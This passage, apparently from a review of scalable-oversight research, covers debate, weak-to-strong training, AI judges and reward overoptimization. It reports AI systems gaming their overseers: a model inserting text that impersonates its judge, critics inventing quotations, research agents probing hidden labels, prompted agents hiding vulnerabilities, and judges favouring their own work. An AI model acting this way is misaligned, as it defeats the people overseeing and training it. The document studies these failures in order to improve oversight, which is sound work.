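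The paper that Bob picks becomes the subject of the next round, and Alice has to break her claim about it into further claims. A single debate is therefore a chain, and Bob has to happen to pick a lie at every level. In general, one debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ measures how sensitive the arguments are (4 in the two-thirds example) and d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1 in 64.

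Repeated debates are filters, though, because a lie only has to be caught once. By the same formula, 293 debates would miss a lie less than 1% of the time. Checking every claim instead would take nearly a million judgments if each claim rested on 99 others. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking people questions and using their answers.

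Repetition works so well here because Bob draws at random each time, so the debates do not consistently miss the same things. But every debate ends with a person judging the last and simplest claim, and in the proof that judgment is correct by definition. If the person is wrong about a certain kind of claim, running the debate another 293 times will not correct the error.

The judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation in which Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob names one that is wrong. For about a million steps, the judge has to read only 23 bits, 20 to locate the disputed step and three for its result and two inputs. In Ashby's terms, the judge is a regulator with tiny capacity that succeeds because someone else does the searching. The proof again assumes that the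 searcher has unlimited computing power, so the problem of obfuscated arguments does not arise.

Some recent work uses a single AI instead of two debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, offers guarantees for this setting. According to Li and colleagues, these hold if the conclusion would stay the same when a small share of the judgments behind it changed, or if the judgments have a special algebraic structure. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a single model advises a person, who accepts a claim only after it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

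Debate relies on the two debaters being real opponents. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and copies of one model may be especially well placed to do so. Proving that honesty is the best strategy also doesn't guarantee that a trained model will adopt it. Li and colleagues' method helps somewhat because honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does, which should make training more stable. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on which dishonest strategy Alice has chosen.

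### When should an overseer step in?

Oversight takes time and money even when the overseer is reliable, so someone has to decide when to use it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this decision as a game between an AI and a human. At each moment, the AI either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can change what happens only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

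The paper's main theorem shows that, under two conditions, more autonomy for the AI does not harm the human as long as the AI does at least as well by acting as by asking. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, in which a single shared quantity rises or falls by exactly as much as either player gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. Second, the human must get no separate benefit from being asked.

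The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human identical rewards. The theorem is then close to a tautology, since whatever is good for one is good for the other, and the hard part of alignment is simply assumed. A weaker, more informative version lets each player's reward also include a private part of at most κ per step. An AI that prefers to act can then leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. For γ = 0.99 the limit is 400κ, so a slight difference in aims could matter a great deal over a long task.

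Overman and Bayati tested the game on a grid where lava had appeared across a route the AI had already learned. The simulated human did not know the way and could only pick a random safe move. After training, the two players avoided the lava completely and intervened about 28% of the time. In a second test, with realistic tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the game also reduced safety violations, but language models played both the AI and the human.

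The human in this game cannot stop an AI that does not ask. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to represent situations where forced intervention is impossible or impractical. The game shows how an AI and its overseer can learn to direct attention where it is needed, but it offers no protection against an AI that has learned not to ask. The overseer is a weak control level because whether it has any influence at all depends partly on the system it oversees.

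Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the overseers more power. The main agent proposes several actions and scores them by how useful they seem. A group of weaker overseers then scores the same actions, and each action receives a penalty Δ for how far its scores differ from those of a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system chooses the action with the highest value of:

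usefulness − λ × Δ

A higher value of λ makes the system more cautious. After each action, the system checks whether a violation occurred and adjusts λ. With a target violation rate of 5% and the step size from one of the experiments, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. One violation therefore offsets 19 safe actions, which keeps the long-run violation rate at or below 5%. Overman and Bayati proved that this long-run limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that a high enough λ always leads to the safe default.

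They tested the method on 300 real software problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the overseers. For each problem the agent wrote three solutions, and about half the time it had instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Without oversight, 55% of the chosen solutions contained a vulnerability. When the controller's target was 5%, 5.0% did. The controller also stayed within about two percentage points of its target when the share of sabotaged solutions suddenly rose from 20% to 80%, which is some evidence that its supervision is stable and doesn't only work against one fixed opponent.

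However, making the system safer cut the share of problems solved from 29% to 14.3%, while always choosing the safe default would have solved 12%. Out of 300 problems, the company would gain about seven more solutions than with the default but also accept 15 hidden vulnerabilities, a trade few companies would want. The results were better in a text-based adventure game with moral choices, where a 15% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's score.

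Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method suits frequent, moderate failures better than rare catastrophes. It regulates by error, so λ rises only after something goes wrong. It also needs a default that is actually safe and a reliable way to detect violations. Detection was easy in the software test because the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities. In ordinary use, the controller would treat every unnoticed violation as a safe action and become slightly less cautious. If a company noticed only half of the violations, a controller with a 5% target could let the true rate reach 10% while recording only 5%.

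## Experiments in which weaker AI systems judge or train stronger ones

Overman and Bayati could count violations because they had planted the vulnerabilities themselves. In most experiments on weak overseers, researchers similarly choose questions with known answers, hide the answers from the overseer, and measure how often its verdicts are right.

Cybernetic theory suggests three reasons why a less capable overseer might still do well. The capability gap may be narrow enough that the overseer can make most of the necessary distinctions by itself. The overseer may receive extra information. Or the task may be easier to check than to do, as when a chess arbiter stops a grandmaster's illegal moves. The reason matters because an overseer that succeeds only because the gap is narrow may fail once it has to oversee a stronger model.

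### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge can question it. In the standard version, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts its answer has an accuracy of 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the errors in consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

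In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported encouraging results for debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debaters argued about a long text that the judge could not read, but they could show the judge quotations from it. Language model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Under consultancy, by contrast, stronger consultants made the judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

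The judges in this experiment mainly needed information, and the debaters supplied it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Debate helped the judges see more, as wiping the windscreen would help Ashby's driver, but this doesn't show that a weak judge can follow an argument beyond its own ability.

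Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and added a comparison in which the judge answered the question alone. Debate generally beat consultancy. But as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had no private information.

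Consultancy is also a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat if the consultant has to lie half the time. In "open" consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers, so if it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75% instead of 50%. The 2024 study found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy. Debate helped when the stronger model was wrong and did some harm when it was right. That could still make debate the better choice for an overseer, whose job is mostly to catch wrong answers.

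### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues mainly compared debate with open consultancy. In their form of debate, one model proposes an answer and a critic, another instance of the same model, says whether it agrees. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

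They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The last column of the table shows the share of correct debate verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
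| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, though the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two results are indistinguishable from zero.

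A narrow gap in ability between judge and debater does not explain the pattern, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, against five in eight for its debater, and still benefited. The puzzles are easier to check than to solve, since finding the rule is hard but anyone can test a proposed rule against the examples.

Every debater was better at checking answers than at solving problems. The models solved 60–74% of the problems and correctly classified 76–91% of the proposed answers. A critic that approved every answer would be right only about as often as the proposer, so these figures reflect real skill at checking. But the two pairs that gained nothing also had this advantage.

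In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their judges also stopped checking once they had a critic. The smaller gpt-oss model had checked 82% of the time under consultancy, but in debates it mostly summarised the critic's objection, treating it as testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must know something the judge does not, and that the judge must verify what the critic says. They could not tell whether either condition would be enough alone, because they had only five pairs and neither condition was met in the same two.

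Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds of argument. In the three successful pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect answers. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not work as well, because the second consultant mostly added more advocacy.

A very weak judge may do better with less argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A consensus is easier to follow than a debate, but it also removes the objection that would alert the judge when both advisers are wrong.

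### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people as well as models. They wrote questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", and recruited 507 participants. Roughly half began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

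Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a different group, accuracy stayed about the same after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's answers and weighting them by confidence gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was a useful signal because participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

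This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, even with a wide gap between the judges and the debaters. Debate is less impressive here as a method of oversight, because random guessing would have scored 50% and a company could hardly rely on verdicts that are wrong two times in five.

Language models gained less. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but three other proprietary models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

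The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little, and their results are not much of a test of weak oversight. Gemma's result is more worrying. The model was much weaker than its debaters, had no extra information except their arguments, and did no better than chance after the debates. Adding more judges did not fix this kind of problem. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, and panels of identical models became less accurate when they had to agree on a verdict.

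### Training against a weak judge

A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts train the model it judges. An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training models to debate made their judge 4 percentage points more accurate. It did not measure whether the trained models gave better answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did measure the answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the gap was narrow throughout.

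In the comparison condition, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times, with the share of favourable votes serving as the reward. At first the model got better at mathematics. Then its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising, a pattern known as reward hacking. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

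This is the clearest case of capture in these experiments. The judge still read every solution and its scores still determined the training, but the model it was supposed to correct had learned to control those scores, without being told to deceive the judge.

In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the votes the solver did not. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of falling. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% of problems solved, against 72.6% without the critic. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the improvement that true answers provided. The stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a company without known answers cannot tell when to stop training.

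Debate worked here partly because the critic improved together with the solver, so the arguments reaching the unchanged judge adapted to the model it was judging. In preliminary tests, training with a critic that never learned did no better than training without one. This fits Conant and Ashby's modest point that the best rule for responding to a system changes when the system's statistics do.

The critic, which had no word limit, then wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players. They limited the critic to 150 words, which solved the problem but also prevented longer explanations that might have helped.

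When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic learned to invent quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy nearly to that of the ordinary judge with a single criticism. The weaker judge therefore benefited from an extra round during training, unlike the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested on finished answers.

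Mathematics was also harder to check than one might expect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. A flaw in the reasoning did not prove the answer wrong, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem itself, in which case checking was no easier than solving.

### Learning from a weak teacher

In the experiments described so far, the stronger model tried to persuade the weaker one. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model instead trains on labels from a weak model, and researchers test whether the strong model outperforms the weak one.

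A strong model can outperform the weaker teacher that labels its training data because it already has relevant knowledge from earlier training, and the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Suppose a teacher is right on 60% of questions with two possible answers. If its errors are random, no rule predicts them, and the student may do best by learning the true pattern. If the teacher usually prefers the longer answer, the student can learn that rule instead and apply it more consistently than the teacher did.

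The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the teacher's score, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score when it is trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher.

Burns and colleagues introduced the problem of training a stronger model with a weaker one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 often performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 when the training encouraged it to stay confident when it disagreed with a label.

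More recently, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters had to teach one with four billion to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

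The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. Starting each agent in a different direction, even a vague one, helped. Without different starting directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of the two best methods on other tasks. One scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They had tried only one idea and a simple way of scoring, so this doesn't settle whether the approach works, but a PGR of 0.97 between two small models is weak evidence about large ones.

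The agents also looked for ways around the task. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some found hidden labels by submitting two sets of predictions that differed in one answer and seeing which scored higher. The researchers had predicted none of this. They were able to detect and disqualify these entries because a person could still understand the agents' methods.

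Performance gap recovered (PGR) made the work easy to automate because it gave the agents a single measure of whether an idea had succeeded. In a real case of oversight, nobody could calculate PGR, because calculating its performance ceiling requires correct labels that the overseer does not have.

Agents have since taken on problems closer to practical safety training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that significantly reduced ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. These failures were already well understood and had benchmarks. For research without such measures, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents are likely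 to produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody detects, even if they aren't trying to sabotage it. Its proposed tests include research problems that people solved after an agent's training data ended, so the agent has not seen the known answer.

### People who check an AI's answers

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who consulted a language model beat both the model and unassisted people on difficult questions, which suggests that a person with an AI assistant might be a better overseer than either alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise believing the model, a strategy that works only while people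 know things the model does not.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In both, the model's initial answer was right on about three-quarters of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to the model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answers. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These arguments made no significant difference overall but helped when the model was wrong, much as debate had helped the weak judges in 2024.

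The second experiment gave people a better chance of answering correctly. The 106 participants were paid freelancers who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%.

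On average, the participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which people who expect an answer to be right take any supporting detail as evidence for it. The effect persisted in a later part of the experiment, where participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but their research did not improve on simply accepting the model's answers.

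Another ten people worked without AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the model's answers. With so few people, this may mean only that these two were unusually good researchers. Still, it suggests that having some reviewers reach their own verdict before they see the AI's would be an inexpensive precaution.

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and current models are right more often. I expect that to make the bias worse, because reviewers have even better reason to assume the next answer is correct.

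None of the three favourable conditions held here. The participants knew much less than the model, the extra information did not reach them in a form they could use, and checking a point of evidence law takes much of the expertise needed to answer it. Even in programming, checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs for problems they could solve themselves.

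### Systems with aims of their own

Almost all of these experiments measure accuracy on questions with known answers. The stronger model may be wrong, or may argue for a false answer because a researcher told it to, but it has no goal beyond the exercise. An overseer that works well with such a model could still fail with one that behaves well during tests and differently at other times.

Kenton and colleagues came a little closer in their 2026 experiments by instructing the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. At first the solver made strange leaps in its reasoning and sometimes gave itself away, but it later solved problems normally and reached about the same accuracy as a model with ordinary instructions. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, training did not stop the critic from fabricating errors.

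The researchers call it a relatively mild test. The solver's bad aim was solely to give wrong answers, which the judge penalised. An aim that left its answers to mathematics problems unchanged would have brought no penalty, so training would not have tended to remove it.

Weak-to-strong training has a related difficulty. Several of the agents' methods let the strong model influence which of its teacher's labels counted. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model grouped similar cases. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, started from the strong model's judgments and relied on them more heavily wherever the teacher seemed unreliable. This makes sense when the student knows more than its teacher and has no stake in the outcome. If the student did have a stake, the same methods would let it influence its own correction, and that influence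 would grow with the capability gap.

Overman and Bayati's software experiment came closest to a real contest between an agent and its weaker overseers, but there too, a prompt gave the agent its bad goal.

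## Experiments on AI overseers that share the errors of what they oversee

An AI overseer can fail even if nobody breaks a rule and the overseen system has no bad goal. The auditors in Gujarat misreported emissions for plants that chose and paid them. An AI judge has nothing to gain from a lenient verdict, but it may still pass bad work because it would have made the same mistake. If its verdicts also train the other model, both can drift toward the same errors.

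### Do judges favour their own work?

Language models that act as judges often give high marks to their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) linked this to self-recognition. Extra training changed how well models could pick out their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it favoured them. The researchers treated this as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference.

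A judge may give its own answer a high mark because the answer really is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures bias as the difference between the judge's marks and "gold judgments", which stand in for true quality. If a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 and the gold judgments give them 7, its bias is one point. *UDA* (2025) instead compared each judge with other judges on one set of questions. It found biases from −38% to +90%, where a negative figure means that the model under-rated its own work.

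Incompetence can look like bias even when a judge's verdicts are compared with true quality. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may be unable to recognise anyone's wrong answer to it, including its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model and measured again. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the first likelihood exceeded the second.

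Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded this baseline. On one set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On mathematics, a much smaller Qwen model gave its own wrong answers a 48% chance, slightly less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of the models date from 2024, and the larger ones tended to show more real self-preference, so the 10.4% figure could be higher for current judges.

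The other 90% of the apparent bias still matters for oversight. A judge that cannot recognise wrong answers to a certain kind of problem is a poor overseer, whoever wrote them. If it oversees a copy of itself, the copy will make mistakes most often on that same kind of problem. Roytburg and colleagues' control removes this effect from the measure of self-preference, but a hospital or software company that relies on the judge is still exposed to the errors it misses.

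Labels can also create a bias where none existed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no correct answer, so that differences in quality could not explain the scores. Without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own selections and, if anything, slightly favoured those of others. Labels raised the judges' scores for selections marked as their own and lowered them for selections marked as another's, even when the labels were false.

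*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a similar effect with actions. Models rated an action as safer and more correct when the conversation presented it as their own than when it described the same action neutrally. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated, so it should be near its strongest when a coding agent reviews its own changes at the end of the same conversation. A company can easily reduce this bias by starting a new conversation for the review and removing any sign of who did the work.

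### Judges and similar models

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a different model as the judge is enough to avoid shared errors. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. The rate at which the models agree is a poor measure, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make errors independently will both be right on 81% of questions.

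Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement one would expect from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their answers are unrelated, both are right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and both choose the same wrong option 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 3% of the time, so they should agree on 52% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, that is 24 points above chance out of a possible 48, and κ is 24/48 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

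Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult exam questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judge models. The judges marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Every judge passed more answers from models similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84.

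Better models both resemble the judges more and deserve higher marks, which explains part of that correlation. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

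This looks like a mild form of capture that needs no persuasion. The analysts in the Hugging Face case took on the agents' viewpoint while reading, whereas a judge that resembles the system it oversees starts with much the same viewpoint. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Testing for a causal link would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do this reliably.

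### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

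More recent models do not obviously do better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Raw figures like these overstate how far a common origin makes models fail together, because one wrong option may be so tempting that even unrelated models would choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating from other pairs of models how tempting each wrong answer is. It then counts two models as unusually alike only if they agree more than those estimates predict. The correction helps find the cause of shared errors, but it does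 not make a vote any safer, since a vote fails whether the models chose the same wrong answer because of their training or because that answer was tempting.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated shared errors into a number of independent votes. Nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 questions, the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The number of votes the panel is really worth is:

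n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent votes if φ is 0 and to one vote if φ is 1. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The first five judges already provide 90% of that, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 2.6.

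The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, the panel would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 questions, where less than one such case would be expected with unrelated errors. These questions are a real example of the blind spot assumed in the earlier calculation about stacked overseers. Even when the judges were unanimous, their verdict was wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

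People also disagree on some of these questions, so a shared "error" may occasionally be a reasonable minority reading. This cannot be the whole explanation, because nine judges again provided only as much information as two independent ones when they had to choose the better of two replies. Kohli also found that the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points on another set of sentences, which supports Heylighen and Joslyn's advice to improve one level before adding more.

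### Training too hard against a learned reward

In a common method of training language models, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgment, as the infrared sensor was for comfort. Pushing the score too high can make the answers worse, a problem called reward hacking or over-optimization.

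Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

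To describe the curve, they used the distance *d* between the original model and the optimized one. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. If the system simply generates many answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gold score follows:

R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning, in which training changes the model itself, it follows:

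R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. In the first case, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. By the same reasoning, the gains in the second case disappear at about 2.7 times the peak distance. A company that sees only the proxy's score cannot tell where it is on the curve.

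Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. A model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly reassuring about capability gaps, although both are tiny by current standards.

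Some newer methods train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, the most that training can improve the true score is roughly proportional to:

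√min(K, log M)

K is the divergence from the original model and M is the number of comparisons. The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Training can do no better than find the best of those answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the limit on improvement by only about 41%.

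The tests used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97–99% of the variation. The formula implies that a company that wants to train twice as far from the original model, as measured by K, has to square its number of comparisons. Otherwise the extra training mostly exploits the proxy's errors. Ashby's law puts a similar limit on regulators.

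The reward model stays fixed in these experiments, so only the trained model changes. Drift in the full sense requires the overseer to change as well, which happens when the trained model's output is used to train its next overseer.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's output can carry more than its visible content. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They filter out everything except numbers, then train a "student" that starts from the same base model on the lists. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

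Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model. They also had a theoretical reason, which Tang, Anand and Paulo summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). If two models start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training one to imitate the other on *any* data moves its weights towards the other's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes, more specifically, that the student learns an internal direction with the same effect as the teacher's instruction. The signal was useful to another model of the same family but not across families.

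Tang and colleagues varied one shared property at a time, using small models with known training histories. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the typical increase in probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
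|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the smallest of these effects occurred too often to be chance. Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base model, but it is far weaker.

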